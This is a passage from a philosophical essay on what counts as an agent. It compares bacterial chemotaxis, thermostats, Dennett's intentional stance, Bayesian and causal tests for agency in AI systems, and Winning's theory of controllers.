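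In control terms, *r*/*b* is a reference value for the receptors' activity, and the cell has no reference value for food. An experimenter who applied Powers's test for the controlled quantity would find that the cell holds its tumbling rate steady, not any level of aspartate. The cell climbs the gradient because its receptors respond quickly and reset slowly. It receives only a sequence of rising and falling intensities. As Barandiaran and colleagues point out, it has no access to the gradient as something spread out in space.

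| | Household thermostat | *E. coli* |
|---|---|---|
| What it measures | Air temperature | Attractant bound to receptors |
| What it sets | Whether the furnace is on | How likely the motors are to reverse |
| Reference value | 20°C for the room | A level of receptor activity, with none for food |
| Source of that value | The householder | The cell's own enzymes, shaped by evolution |
| Memory | One bit | Methyl groups that reflect the last few seconds |
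| Who repairs it | An electrician | The cell |
| Result of lasting failure | A cold room | Starvation and the loss of its own machinery |

The thermostat and the bacterium differ in the details of what they measure, set and remember, and a better thermostat could narrow those differences. For closure theorists, the important differences are in repair and failure. If the furnace is broken for a month and the house falls to 5°C, the thermostat is unharmed, but a bacterium that keeps swimming the wrong way loses the energy and material it uses to make its receptors and motors. Soto and Sonnenschein (2025), in *Could Machines Develop Autonomous Agency?*, conclude that any apparent agency in a machine comes from the people who created it.

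The link between chemotaxis and survival is looser than this comparison suggests. In 1969 Julius Adler reported that *E. coli* swims toward some chemicals it can't use, and that mutants unable to break down the sugar galactose still swim toward it. Their receptors respond to the molecule whether or not the cell benefits from it. This complicates the account of Barandiaran and colleagues, who hold that a subsystem acts on the agent like an outside constraint if it follows a fixed norm regardless of the state of the rest of the agent. By that standard, the best-studied form of chemotaxis looks like a thermostat installed in a cell. However, their example is specifically chemotaxis that depends on metabolism, and *E. coli* has another receptor that responds to the cell's energy supply. They leave open how to classify reflexes and other useful behaviour that runs independently of the rest of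 the organism.

### Fields outside and inside

A dung beetle that has collected a ball of dung takes it away from the pile in a straight line before another beetle can steal it. Wherever it starts, it gets back on course after an obstacle. When researchers blocked beetles' view of the sky with small head shields, the beetles could no longer find their way from the pile. Babcock and McShea conclude in *Agency as Internal Control* that the polarised light overhead guides the beetle. The beetle's eyes and brain are necessary, but they contain no information about which way to go.

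Babcock and McShea generalise this into what they call field theory. A thing is goal-directed if it tends to return to a path after a disturbance and to find that path from different starting points. It can do both because it moves within a larger field that guides it wherever it is. By this definition, even a rock falling down a well is minimally goal-directed, because gravity directs it to the bottom.

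A system has agency only if the guiding field and whatever it guides both lie inside the system. Suppose a rip current carries one swimmer out to sea, while another swims out to escape some noisy children. The second swimmer's wish for quiet corresponds to a large pattern of brain activity that directs smaller motor centres, which direct her muscles. Both swimmers are goal-directed, but only the second is an agent with respect to leaving the shore. More levels of internal guidance generally allow more agency, so a beetle has more than a bacterium and a person has more than a beetle. Agency does not require self-maintenance. Babcock and McShea even attribute some agency to a hurricane, because its rotating winds direct the eye within it.

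The two accounts differ on a bacterium in water with no gradient, which keeps running and tumbling but heads in no particular direction. According to Babcock and McShea, Moreno and Mossio would probably deny that this counts as agency, since the movement does nothing for the cell's self-maintenance. Babcock and McShea hold that the cell has more agency there than when it climbs toward food, because no outside field is directing it. They accept that such a cell will starve, and they argue that organisms do best when they give up some agency to the environment.

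This conclusion fits poorly with Babcock and McShea's own account of control. They point out that someone who throws a pair of dice causes the result but does not control it, and that agency depends on control. A bacterium's tumble is much like that throw, because the cell causes it but nothing inside the cell selects where it will point next. Babcock and McShea could say that the cell still controls its flagella, but it controls them in a gradient too.

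Under this theory, a system's agency also depends on where someone draws its boundary. If the system is the thermostat alone, the warm air that guides it is outside the system. If the system is the whole house, the air is an internal field directing a smaller part, and the house gains a little agency. Babcock and McShea accept that agency is uncertain when a system's boundary is uncertain, as in insect colonies. Closure was meant to provide a boundary that does not depend on the observer.

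### Models that reach ahead

The free-energy principle, which the neuroscientist Karl Friston developed, describes agents as systems that keep what they sense close to what a model predicts. Friston suggested in 2018 that a mind begins where the model covers the future consequences of actions the system might take. On a scale of how far ahead the model reaches, a simple thermostat scores close to zero and a person saving for retirement scores very high. *E. coli* scores low but not at the bottom, because it turns down its genes for respiration when it gets warmer, which prepares it for a shortage of oxygen before the shortage arrives. Horibe and Suzuki (2025) use this example in *Agency at the Interface*, but warn that an observer can attribute a predictive model to even a simple feedback system. They therefore separate constraints that a system generates through its own regulation from constraints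 that someone designed to meet an outside objective. An autoencoder, a neural network that learns to compress data, finds its own compact way to represent its input, but its designers chose the objective. The bacterium is a less clear case. Its response to warmth can weaken over generations if warmth stops predicting a lack of oxygen. Horibe and Suzuki take this to show that the constraint belongs to the bacterium's organisation, but it also shows that natural selection put the constraint there.

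### The case against biological agency

Some biologists make much stronger claims than these. Rosslenbroich, Kümmell and Bembé write in *Agency as an Inherent Property of Living Organisms* (2024) that "there is no life without agency". The philosophers of biology James DiFrisco and Richard Gawne reject this way of thinking in *Biological agency: a concept without a research program* (*Journal of Evolutionary Biology*, 2025). They mainly argue against the idea that organisms pursue goals and determine themselves in a way that neither mechanisms nor natural selection can explain.

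DiFrisco and Gawne argue that behaviour alone does not reveal which goal a system has, if it has one. Animals end up dead from many starting points and despite many disturbances, so a definition based on behaviour, like Babcock and McShea's, would make death one of their goals. DiFrisco and Gawne recognise only two kinds of goal-directedness: adaptation, which natural selection explains, and the pursuit of goals that an animal represents in its mind. For example, some insects lay their eggs on car bonnets, apparently mistaking them for water. Past selection explains why they seek out such surfaces, even though doing so now harms them.

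Their example of *Antechinus*, a group of small marsupials, is a problem for closure theorists too. The males mate so frantically that they become anaemic and bleed internally, and they die soon after the breeding season. Males that researchers kept from mating lived longer. The behaviour looks purposeful, yet it destroys the organisation that produces it. Closure theorists have answered that parents and offspring belong to one longer-lived organisation that maintains itself. Their account can then explain the behaviour, but the norm belongs to a lineage rather than to the animal.

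DiFrisco and Gawne reject the claim that an organism's sensitivity to context calls for a non-mechanistic explanation. They say that biologists just widen the mechanism to include the context. For example, what a stem cell turns into depends partly on signals from the surrounding tissue, which biologists can study like any other cause. Wholes can also affect their parts mechanically. The voltage across a nerve cell's membrane opens and closes its ion channels, and the channels in turn change the voltage. By contrast, saying that a wound heals because the organism has the goal of healing does not predict when healing will fail.

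DiFrisco and Gawne find self-determination no easier to test. To show that the whole organism causes something, an experimenter would have to alter the whole without altering any of its parts, which is impossible. Often a part turns out to be responsible, as when a cluster of neurons drives a mammal's daily rhythms. An apparent choice may also be a switch between stable states. Some biologists say *E. coli* makes a decision when it switches to digesting lactose as glucose runs low, but a heated fluid also switches between patterns of flow. They conclude that agency is really a psychological concept. In Quanta Magazine (2026), DiFrisco repeated the warning that applying it to all life risks implying that every organism has a hidden self-awareness.

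In *A response to 'Biological agency'*, the science writer Philip Ball replies that agency is a phenomenon for biologists to explain, not a rival explanation to natural selection. He compares it with photosynthesis and the melting of ice, which are real even though they arise from molecules. A survey for the John Templeton Foundation (2023) likewise compares agency with immunity and metabolism. Ball argues that natural selection gives organisms their goals but doesn't explain how they pursue them. Foxes have adapted to chase hares, but knowing this isn't enough to predict whether a particular fox will give chase or which way the hare will turn.

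Ball is right that adaptation leaves most of behaviour unexplained, but DiFrisco and Gawne never relied on adaptation alone. In *E. coli*, selection explains why the cell has receptors for aspartate, and the molecular mechanism explains how long it swims before changing direction. Ball would need a case where a general theory of agency predicts something that selection and mechanism together do not. He suggests that such a theory might explain, for example, how organisms rank conflicting goals, but he does not yet have one.

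The two sides disagree less than their titles suggest. Ball agrees that downward influence is mechanistic and admits that some proponents have claimed too much. DiFrisco and Gawne accept that the parts of a cell maintain one another, and object only that Moreno and Mossio add nothing to that account by using the word "agency". Fulda, in *Naturalizing Biological Agency*, holds that a scientific account of agency should place it among natural causes and show that explanations need it. Closure is a good attempt to meet the first requirement, while the 2025 critique is most persuasive on the second.

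Bourrat and Barron (2026), in *Agency, goal directedness, and the levels of biological organization*, take a middle position. They propose a test for whether something is a candidate for having goals. Imagine moving it to a random place in its normal environment, and ask whether it would maintain itself and reproduce. A human gene fails because it needs a particular position among the cell's copying machinery. Most organs also fail, while free-living cells, most organisms and whole honeybee colonies pass. The result depends on which environment counts as normal, and passing doesn't prove that a system has goals.

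Bourrat and Barron treat whether to explain something by goals as a separate, practical question. Such explanations are often shorter and can suggest hypotheses, but they can leave out critical details. "*E. coli* swims toward food" is a good guide to where most of the cells will gather, but it is wrong for Adler's mutants, which swim toward a sugar they cannot eat.

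## The interpretive view: agency as what a description explains

Bourrat and Barron distinguish the question of whether a bacterium has goals from the question of whether ascribing goals to it helps to explain it. The philosopher Daniel Dennett thought that a system does have goals if explaining it by goals works well enough. In *Intentional Systems* (1971) he examined systems whose behaviour people can, at least sometimes, explain and predict by ascribing beliefs and desires to them. In *True believers* (1981) he went further and held that any system for which this method gives many reliable predictions is a believer in the full sense of the word.

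### Three stances

Dennett describes three strategies for predicting what a system will do, which he calls stances. From the physical stance, an observer works from the system's physical state and the laws of nature. *Grokking the Intentional Stance* gives the example of predicting a rock's path down a slope from gravity and friction. From the design stance, the observer assumes that the system will do what its designer meant it to do, usually without looking inside. A cook who sets a timer for ten minutes expects it to ring then, whether it contains a spring or a chip. From the intentional stance, the observer treats the system as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe and want in its situation, and predicts that it will do whatever serves those wants.

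All three methods work on a chess computer. In principle, someone could calculate the currents in its chips, and a programmer could trace its program line by line. An opponent instead looks for the computer's best move. This is by far the quickest method but also the riskiest, since it fails if the hardware is faulty or the program plays badly.

Dennett imagines a prediction contest between an ordinary human and a Martian who can predict everything on Earth from physics alone. The human hears a woman on the phone asking her husband to bring home a bottle of wine, and predicts that a car will soon arrive with a bottle in it. The Martian reaches the same result by calculating the path of every particle. Lancaster University's *The intentional stance* recounts that this includes the car slowing at an intersection five miles from the house, where it would otherwise have hit another vehicle. The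 human's prediction would look like magic to the Martian because it was correct even though the human knew nothing about the intersection.

The method applies to many things, including thermostats. Stephen Stich points out in *Dennett on Intentional Systems* (2011) that any object counts as an intentional system if we can usefully predict it by assuming that it will behave rationally. Jonathan Bennett, in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, spells out such a description for a thermostat: at noon it closed the switch because it perceived that the room was below 65 degrees Fahrenheit, wanted the room to be at 65, and thought that closing the switch would raise the temperature.

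Bennett adds what he calls a unity condition. An animal looks for food in many ways, and different sensory inputs trigger different ones. A physiologist may find nothing that these mechanisms share and that other behaviour lacks, except that they lead to food. "It wants food" then groups together behaviour that physiology would not. A household thermostat has only one mechanism, which already explains everything that "it wants 65 degrees" would explain.

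### Real patterns

A description can be useful without being true. Navigators can work out their position by treating the stars as lights fixed to a turning sphere, though no such sphere exists. If "the rat wants the cheese" is only a convenient way to predict what the rat will do, the rat's desire may be no more real than the sphere.

In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) replies with a test for when a pattern is real. He prints pictures of 900 dots each, with alternating runs of ten black and ten white dots that form stripes, and adds random noise. Sending a picture dot by dot takes 900 bits. If the noise has changed only 1% of the dots, the sender can describe the stripes and list nine exceptions. With an efficient code, the exceptions take about 73 bits. At 25% noise they take about 730, and at 50% they take all 900, because nothing is left of the stripes. Dennett counts a pattern as real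 if some description of the data is shorter than the dot-by-dot list, "whether or not anyone can concoct it". The stripes would still be there if the same data arrived as a string of letters and digits, though hardly anyone would notice them.

He extends the argument from stripes to minds using the Game of Life, which the mathematician John Conway invented. It runs on a grid of cells, each on or off. At every tick, a cell with exactly two neighbours on stays as it is, a cell with exactly three comes on or stays on, and all others go off. Anyone who applies this rule can predict the whole future of the grid without error. Yet some groups of cells behave like objects. A five-cell "glider" moves across the grid, and another group, an "eater", can destroy it in four ticks and then repair itself. Someone could in principle use such parts to build a computer of about ten trillion cells and program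 it to play chess. Two observers could then both describe the grid correctly, but one who knew only the rule would have to update trillions of cells hundreds of thousands of times to predict the next move, while one who recognised the chess player could often work it out in their head, at some risk of error.

Dennett also argues that people can beat chance by a wide margin when they bet on what others will do by attributing beliefs and desires to them. Astrologers, he says, have got rich only by selling their predictions, not by betting on them.

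This is a good answer to the charge of pure fiction, because whether a description shortens the data or wins bets is a fact about the world. But it allows more than one description to be right. Dennett imagines two observers, Brown and Jones, who credit a woman named Ella with somewhat different beliefs. Both predict her well over the years. They sometimes disagree, perhaps about whether she will order steak or lobster, and each attributes his own wrong predictions to noise. If neither has the better record, Dennett holds that no deeper fact decides which beliefs are really Ella's. He calls his position mild realism. The philosopher Jerry Fodor thought beliefs would be real only if the same pattern also showed up as structures in the brain. Millhouse (2021) proposes a stricter criterion than Dennett's, based on how hard it is to read the pattern off the physical system. The system contains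 the pattern if a short program can do the translation, but not if the translation needs a long list of special cases.

### Goals against rules

Dennett left the observer to judge which stance works best. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turned the comparison into a calculation. They consider a system that takes an input and produces an output at each time step. The observer can describe it as a device, by stating a rule that maps what has happened so far to the next output, or as an agent, by stating a goal and working out which outputs would best achieve it, with some allowance for mistakes.

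Write *x* for the inputs and *y* for the outputs. *M*_g(*y* | *x*) is the probability that the goal descriptions together give to the observed outputs, with each goal weighted by how plausible it was beforehand. *M*_d(*y* | *x*) is the same for the rules. If the observer starts with even odds between agent and device, Bayes' rule gives

P(agent | *x*, *y*) = *M*_g(*y* | *x*) ÷ [*M*_g(*y* | *x*) + *M*_d(*y* | *x*)].

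In an example with illustrative numbers, a cleaning robot makes ten moves across a tiled floor, choosing among four directions each time. The observer considers four goals and four rules, giving equal weight to each goal and equal weight to each rule. Every goal or rule assigns a probability of 0.91 to the move it predicts and 0.03 to each of the other three. The goal of reaching the charging dock predicts all ten of the robot's moves, while the best rule, "go straight and turn right at a wall", predicts eight. The other goals and rules fit so badly that they hardly affect the result.

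- Goal: ¼ × 0.91¹⁰ ≈ 0.097
- Rule: ¼ × 0.91⁸ × 0.03² ≈ 0.00011
- P(agent) ≈ 0.097 ÷ (0.097 + 0.00011) ≈ 0.999

If the rule gets two moves wrong, the robot is almost certainly an agent. If the rule had favoured all ten moves, the probability would have been 0.5. Orseau and colleagues place the thermostat near this point, because "if it is too cold, start heating" and "keep the room close to the set temperature" are about equally simple. The result also depends on the observer's list. If the observer had considered 100 rules instead of four, each rule would have started with a hundredth of the weight instead of a quarter. For the same ten moves, all fitting both the goal and the rule, the probability of an agent would then have been 0.96 instead of 0.5.

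Orseau and colleagues tested the method on a triangle moving through a small maze, with four coloured balloons as the possible goals. Each rule chose the next move from the previous move and the contents of the cell directly ahead, which allows about 10¹⁴ different rules. The table gives the negative natural logarithm of the probability that each kind of description assigned to a path. Lower values are better, and a difference of 2.3 means a factor of ten in probability.

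| Path | Rules | Goals | Better description |
|---|---|---|---|
| In circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 | Rule |
| Along the walls | 20.1 | 45.6 | Rule |
| Straight to a balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 | Goal |
| To a balloon in 66 steps instead of 36 | 83.5 | 72.0 | Goal |
| Toward one balloon, then another, with a single goal allowed | 64.5 | 92.1 | Rule |
| The same path, with changes of goal allowed | 64.5 | 30.3 | Goal |
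| 100 random moves | 141.6 | 144.1 | Rule |

The clear cases come out as most people would expect. The method did well on the 66-step path, where it still counted the triangle as an agent even though the triangle took nearly twice as long as necessary. The wall-following result is less informative because the list of goals didn't include avoiding walls. Orseau and colleagues say that it might be tempting to describe this triangle as wanting to avoid walls, but that this description is less appealing than a simple rule for turning. Their calculation never compared the two.

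The formula gives the random path a 92% probability of being a device. Guessing among the four directions with equal probability would have scored 138.6, better than either description, so by Dennett's test the path contains no pattern for them to capture. The formula still has to divide all the probability between the two descriptions, so a high figure for "device" doesn't mean the observer has found a rule.

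An observer could avoid hand-picked lists by considering every rule that a computer can run and giving shorter programs more weight. But some of those programs contain a general planner, which takes any goal and computes the best actions. Anything describable as an agent can then also be described as a device, using a program that is longer only by the fixed length of the planner. Orseau and colleagues consider penalising programs that take a long time to run. But this penalty doesn't count the time agent descriptions need for planning, so almost everything may then look like an agent. To compensate, they suggest penalising each goal by twice its length. This is reasonable, but it is another choice the observer has to make.

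### What the system would have done instead

A trajectory records only what a system did. Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, object that a comparison based on it can mistake luck for purpose. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe stops the water perfectly, but it would not adapt if the pipe were wider. They also point out that when a system makes a single yes-or-no decision, its behaviour is already too short for any goal to describe it more briefly.

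"Discovering Agents" defines an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects. A policy is the rule a system uses to turn its information into actions. The paper's example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and otherwise on the left. The floor is icy, so the mouse moves the way it intended with probability 0.75 and otherwise slides the opposite way. If it heads right, its chance of getting the cheese is 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7. If someone puts the cheese on the left nine times in ten instead, heading right succeeds only 30% of the time, and a mouse that has had time to learn this will go left.

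The full test has several steps:

1. Choose the variables, here the mouse's choice, its position and whether it gets the cheese.
2. Change how one variable depends on the others, for example by moving the cheese, and give the system a chance to find out.
3. See whether its policy changes.
4. Repeat this with the choice cut off from its effects. If the policy no longer responds, the system was adapting for the sake of those effects, and the choice counts as a decision.
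5. Cut each outcome off from whatever it leads to. If the mouse's position no longer affected its chance of cheese, it would stop adapting to the ice, so position is only a means. It adapts to the cheese for the cheese's own sake.

Kenton and colleagues imagine changing a thermostat's heater so that it cools the room. An installed thermostat with a setpoint of 20°C still turns the heater on at 19.5°C, so the room gets colder and the heater never turns off. When someone opens a window, the thermostat runs the heater for longer but follows the same rule. It can adjust its output but not its policy, so it is not an agent. Its designers, however, would have built it differently if they had known that the heater cools. If the switch had been connected to nothing, they would have had no reason to prefer one rule to another, so they were adapting the design for its effect on the temperature. The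 thermostat together with the process that created it is therefore an agent.

The same distinction applies to reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards. Kenton and colleagues count the training process as an agent because it would produce a different policy in a different environment. The finished policy usually isn't an agent, because it no longer changes. They consider it an important insight that much of a simple agent's goal-directedness often comes from whatever created it.

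Under the causal test, a bacterium whose receptors are fixed is in much the same position as the thermostat, with evolution in place of the designers. Adler's mutants keep swimming toward a sugar they cannot digest, and only natural selection, over generations, would change that. Barandiaran and colleagues count the bacterium as an agent because of how it maintains itself, which the causal test does not consider. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, three of whom also worked on *Discovering Agents*, treat adaptation as a matter of degree. A person who feels cold puts on a coat, while a species may take thousands of years to grow warmer fur. The researchers suggest measuring how fast and how well a system adapts, and to which changes, and list doing this for language models as future work.

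Kenton and colleagues prove that their procedure finds the right decisions and goals, but the proof assumes that agents respond optimally to every change and that the experimenter can make any variable depend on its causes in any way. It also assumes that different agents don't share a goal, so the procedure counts a person and a robot assistant with the same goal as one agent. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) adds that the mouse example contains an agent if the modeller includes variables for how things depend on one another, but not otherwise, although the two models are essentially the same. It proposes measuring how well a goal predicts behaviour, which gives a degree of goal-directedness rather than a yes or no.

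Kenton and colleagues accept that the result depends on the choice of variables. In their example, the variables are the blueprint for a thermometer, the finished thermometer, and whether its readings are correct. When the model includes all three, the blueprint is a decision and correct readings are the goal. The thermometer becomes the decision if the modeller leaves out only the blueprint, and the goal if the modeller leaves out only the readings. They find each result reasonable in its context, since each reflects part of what the designer did.

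### Frames of reference

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, argue that this is true of agency in general. They say that any measurement of a system's agency is relative to a reference frame, a set of prior commitments about what to count. They start from the three conditions of Barandiaran and colleagues and split the last, normativity, into having a goal and adapting to pursue it. They argue that an observer has to make a choice before applying any of the resulting four conditions.

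- **Boundary.** A stick in someone's hand can belong to the person or to the surroundings, depending on what the person is doing with it. Likewise, someone studying a learning program can draw its boundary around a whole neural network or around the last few layers, and the program's best policy may differ between the two.
- **Source of action.** We say that a bird flaps its own wings and that a wrecking ball knocks over a wall. But whether a causal model shows the action starting in the system depends on which variables the modeller put in, as Kenton and colleagues found.
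- **Goal.** Any behaviour fits some goal. If every outcome earns a reward of zero, then whatever a system does is optimal. A rock could have the goal of convincing everyone that it is a rock. An observer who wants to exclude such goals needs a principle for doing so, such as simplicity or usefulness in prediction.
- **Adaptation.** A system that responds differently to different inputs adapts in one sense. If it always gives the same response to the same input, it is also following a fixed rule, and in that sense it doesn't adapt.

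Agency requires all four, so if any of them depends on the frame, agency does too. Abel and colleagues present this as a philosophical argument and leave a proof and a formal definition of frames for later work. They also leave open how to choose a frame, though they suggest that predictive or explanatory power might serve as a criterion.

Abel and colleagues show that observers have to make choices before they can measure agency, but they give less support for the further claim that those choices are arbitrary. Some frames are worse than others. For example, attributing a goal to a rock does not help anyone predict what it will do. The comparison with physics is also incomplete. A passenger's speed depends on whether we measure it relative to the train or to the ground, but physicists have an exact rule for converting one figure into the other. Abel and colleagues offer no such rule for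 agency, so when two frames give different results for a thermostat, it is unclear whether both describe the same fact.

Barandiaran and colleagues would object to the first step. They required an agent to distinguish itself from its surroundings, so that no observer would have to do it. Abel and colleagues cite them for this condition but treat the boundary as something we choose. A cell's own enzymes build its membrane, and the membrane stays where it is even if a biologist chooses to study the cell together with the drop of water around it. Abel and colleagues list other possible boundaries, but they also need a reason to think that the membrane matters no more than those do.

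### The lookup table and the missing observer

A second objection is that behaviour doesn't always reveal how a system produces it. A lookup table that stored a response to every possible sequence of inputs could match a chess champion move for move without working anything out, and a purely behavioural test would have to classify the two alike. The causal test can distinguish the champion from a table that covers only the original rules, because that table would keep playing by them if the rules changed so that the loser won. But the test gives a system the chance to find out about the change, and a larger table could include responses to that news as well.

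One reply is that nobody could build such a table. With only ten possible inputs at each step, a table covering every sequence of twenty steps needs 10²⁰ rows. Anything that behaves this well in practice must take shortcuts, and finding good shortcuts looks a lot like working things out. Another reply is that some person or process had to fill in the rows. Kenton and colleagues could count that process as part of the system, as they do with the thermostat's designers. Both replies are reasonable, but they appeal to how the behaviour came about, which the interpretive view was supposed to make unnecessary.

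The more consistent reply is to accept the result, as Orseau and colleagues do for the policy network of AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go at a high level. The network reacts to each position without searching ahead. Describing it as a mechanism means listing a huge number of apparently arbitrary weights, while "it wants to win" is very short. On their account, the network is an agent because describing it by its goal is so much simpler, and a lookup table that plays equally well is an agent for the same reason. Anyone who thinks the table is missing something has to explain what that is and why it matters if it never affects a move.

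This view still risks a regress. If a description makes something an agent, someone seems to have to give that description, and that person is presumably an agent too. Barandiaran and colleagues raised this problem about boundaries. Dennett's criterion partly avoids it because it requires only that a shorter description exist. Orseau and colleagues replace the human observer with a program that compares descriptions using Bayes' rule, and such a program doesn't need to be an agent. Someone still has to choose the goals, the rules and their starting weights, but this is a weaker dependence on an observer, which scientists accept whenever they choose a statistical model.

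Weak dependence may be an adequate account of a thermostat's agency. It is harder to accept in Ella's case, because she has her own views about what she believes and may think that Brown is right and Jones is wrong. Dennett can treat her opinion as more behaviour for Brown and Jones to predict. Winning, by contrast, holds that the regress ends with controllers that sort their inputs and outputs into their own categories.

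## Winning's view: controllers with their own standard of control

Winning starts from two assumptions that seem to conflict. The first is that agents are real and not just useful posits, because an agent would have to do the positing. The second is that no single correct line separates agents from everything else, and that whether something counts as an agent depends on a perspective.

### Whose perspective comes first?

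The conflict is sharper because Winning also counts agents as mechanisms. A mechanism is a set of parts whose organisation explains what the whole does, and biologists divide the same tissue into different parts depending on what they want to explain. Winning concludes that mechanisms exist as mechanisms only relative to a perspective. Each agent would then need an earlier agent to take a perspective on it, which is the regress that Barandiaran and colleagues raised about boundaries.

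*The role of the observer in goal-directed behavior* (2017) has a similar difficulty. It argues that observers ascribe agency when doing so helps them predict, and that the observer is the interesting part of agency. When people ascribe agency to themselves, the observer has to be in the same brain as the self it observes, and the essay acknowledges that it can't complete its account from there.

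Winning drops the assumption that the perspective has to come from outside the system, which he calls external perspectivalism. In his view, internal perspectivalism, a system can count as a controller or an agent because of its own perspective. This looks circular, since a system must exist before it can have a perspective. Winning answers with Dennett's idea of a real pattern. The system is already an organisation of physical constraints, meaning limits on how its parts can move and change, before anyone describes it. If some organisations of this kind amount to having a perspective, no earlier observer is needed.

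Winning's answer works only if having a perspective requires much less than having a mind. Which systems have a perspective must also be a physical fact, or the account will again depend on an observer.

### Sorting without a mind

Winning treats a perspective as a fixed way of sorting things into types. He takes the main idea from the theoretical biologist Howard Pattee, who called it selective loss of detail. To recognise houses, you have to respond to what distinguishes them from other buildings and ignore whether they have four windows or five. The philosopher Fred Dretske likewise argued that a machine must discard some information to treat two different things as the same.

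On Winning's account, an enzyme has a perspective on which molecules count as the same, even though it has no nervous system. Many molecules collide with it, but only those of the right kind bind and set off its reaction, and slight differences in shape among them don't change the result. Winning does not mean that the enzyme thinks or feels anything.

Winning believes that standards depend on sorting of this kind. In *Internal perspectivalism* (2020), he imagines mice whose hearing has become sensitive to the band of frequencies in which the hawks that hunt them make noise. A mutation then makes some hawks silent in that band. When a mouse fails to hear one of these hawks, its hearing is malfunctioning if its task is to detect hawks, but working properly if its task is to detect sounds in that band. The history of natural selection fits both descriptions of the task. He raises the same problem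 for theories that define function by self-maintenance, because biologists can describe how an organism maintains itself in more or less detail. Moreno and Mossio accept that functions are relative to such a description, but Winning thinks this makes the notion of function less useful.

His own solution is easiest to see in a factory run by robots. Some robots assemble parts, while others patrol the factory and send faulty workers to be repaired or scrapped. The inspectors don't need to understand anything. They determine how much detail matters by sorting performances into acceptable and unacceptable, and a worker that fails inspection is malfunctioning by the factory's own standard. That standard would still apply even though an engineer might think it foolish, and even if the whole factory had come together by chance.

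Cells have something similar in proteins such as PERK and Ire1, which detect when too many other proteins have misfolded. Depending on how severe the problem is, they can make the cell produce more of the molecules that help proteins fold, slow its protein production, or destroy itself.

It may still seem unclear what the categories are, since a frog that snaps at a fly could be detecting food, flies, or small dark moving things. Winning replies that the frog has only one category, and that the uncertainty is about how to translate it into a human language. The reply is fair, but it weakens his treatment of the mice. He says that their hearing has a definite standard, which may be impossible to put in our words. His theory therefore implies that the question about silent hawks has an answer, but it doesn't provide that answer.

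### From influence to control

Winning uses the term "observer-worker system" for a system that sorts its inputs and gives an orderly response to each kind. The "worker" part comes from thermodynamics, where work is an orderly transfer of energy and heat a disorderly one. Boltzmann's formula *S* = *k* ln *W* gives a system's entropy *S*, a measure of its disorder, from the number *W* of equally likely arrangements it could be in (*k* is a constant). But the formula doesn't set a threshold at which motion is orderly enough to count as work, and physicists usually leave that choice to whoever sets the problem. An observer-worker system sets its own threshold, because it responds to certain patterns and is insensitive to the rest. It follows the rule "if this kind of input, then that kind of output", which Winning considers the simplest standard a physical system can have by itself.

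In 1969 the philosopher Nicholas Rescher distinguished control from influence, which only makes a result more or less likely. Vitamin pills may influence whether you catch a cold, but they don't let you control it. A casino controls a rigged roulette wheel if it can pick the winning number, but it only influences the wheel if all it can do is shift the odds.

Rescher also described a reservoir that drains through a pipe with two valves, one after the other, each worked by a different person. Either person can stop the water by closing their own valve, so each has full negative control, the power to prevent a result. Neither can make it flow while the other valve is shut, so each has only partial positive control, the power to ensure a result. Together they have full positive and negative control.

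Rescher's definitions refer to "desired" and "undesired" results. Winning keeps the certainty but drops the desire, because biologists find control in cells and even single molecules, which don't desire anything. In his account, a controller selects one output and thereby excludes the others. An autonomous controller, in its simplest form, meets four conditions:

1. It sorts what it measures into discrete categories and ignores differences within each.
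2. It has a discrete set of possible outputs.
3. These outputs are different values of one control parameter, which belongs to whatever it controls.
4. Its physical organisation links each category of input to an output.

The controller sets the control parameter to *u* = *f*(*c*(*x*)), where *x* is the input, *c*(*x*) is the category it falls into, and *f* maps each category to an output. Any two inputs in the same category therefore produce the same *u*. A tossed coin has two discrete outcomes, but it can't select anything because it has no input on which to base a selection.

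The third condition distinguishes controllers from other observer-worker systems. For example, a machine might print a ticket when someone inserts a coin and ring a bell when someone inserts a token. It sorts its inputs and responds to them, but it fails the condition because printing and ringing are not points on a common scale. The condition excludes less than it seems to, though, because we could also describe the machine as setting a single variable, whether the bell rings.

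Pattee regarded even a mapping this simple as an implicit model. *A minimalist account of agency in physics* (2023) ties agency to the capacity for modelling, so it treats Winning's account as close to its own, though less minimal.

### Regulators and controllers

Winning calls a device a regulator if it has a controlling effect but no categories of its own. When people use a regulator for control, the people are doing the controlling.

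The sun keeps the planets in regular orbits, but Winning wants a definition of "controller" that excludes the sun, because otherwise almost anything would count as one. The sun is a regulator rather than a controller because its pull changes smoothly with distance and doesn't sort anything.

He reaches the same conclusion about the Watt governor. Its linkage moves smoothly, so every small change in the engine's speed moves the steam valve a little. No part of the governor stores a reference speed or compares the engine's speed with one. Suppose the valve is half open at 100 revolutions per minute and opens by another 5 percentage points for each revolution per minute lost. The engine then settles at 100 under a load that needs the valve half open, and at 98 under a heavier load that needs it 60% open. The technician who calibrated the governor may call 100 the right speed, but nothing in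 the governor marks 98 as an error.

A light switch, by contrast, is an autonomous controller, even though it does nothing until someone moves it. Its lever is effectively either up or down, and the light is either on or off. The governor is not autonomous in this sense, although it runs unattended. A digital volume knob that converts its position into one of a set of numbers is also a controller, whereas the older kind, which varies an electrical resistance smoothly, is a regulator.

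Another of Winning's controllers is a bicycle gear shifter that moves in clicks. Pressing it has no effect until the force reaches a threshold, and then the chain moves one gear.

Winning writes that an analog thermostat may be a regulator if it has no categories of its own for temperatures and heater settings. A wax-filled radiator valve fits this description, because the wax swells as the room warms and gradually cuts off the hot water. But a household thermostat with a margin on either side of its setpoint sorts temperatures into three ranges and has two outputs, with one bit of memory that determines its output in the middle range. By the four conditions it is an autonomous controller, although Winning uses a thermostat as his example of a regulator. Its own standard also differs slightly from the householder's, because it links the furnace to thresholds of 19.5°C and 20.5°C rather than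 to 20°C.

*A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) gives a different reason for denying that a thermostat is an agent, which is that the device merely reacts and can't evaluate alternatives. That reason applies equally to the wax valve, the household thermostat and the light switch. Winning would agree that none of them is an agent, because he reserves the word "agent" for controllers that can choose between states of affairs.

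### What the standard leaves out

A light switch's standard of control covers only which lever position goes with which state of the light. Winning distinguishes this standard from three other ways to judge a controller, which he thinks people often confuse.

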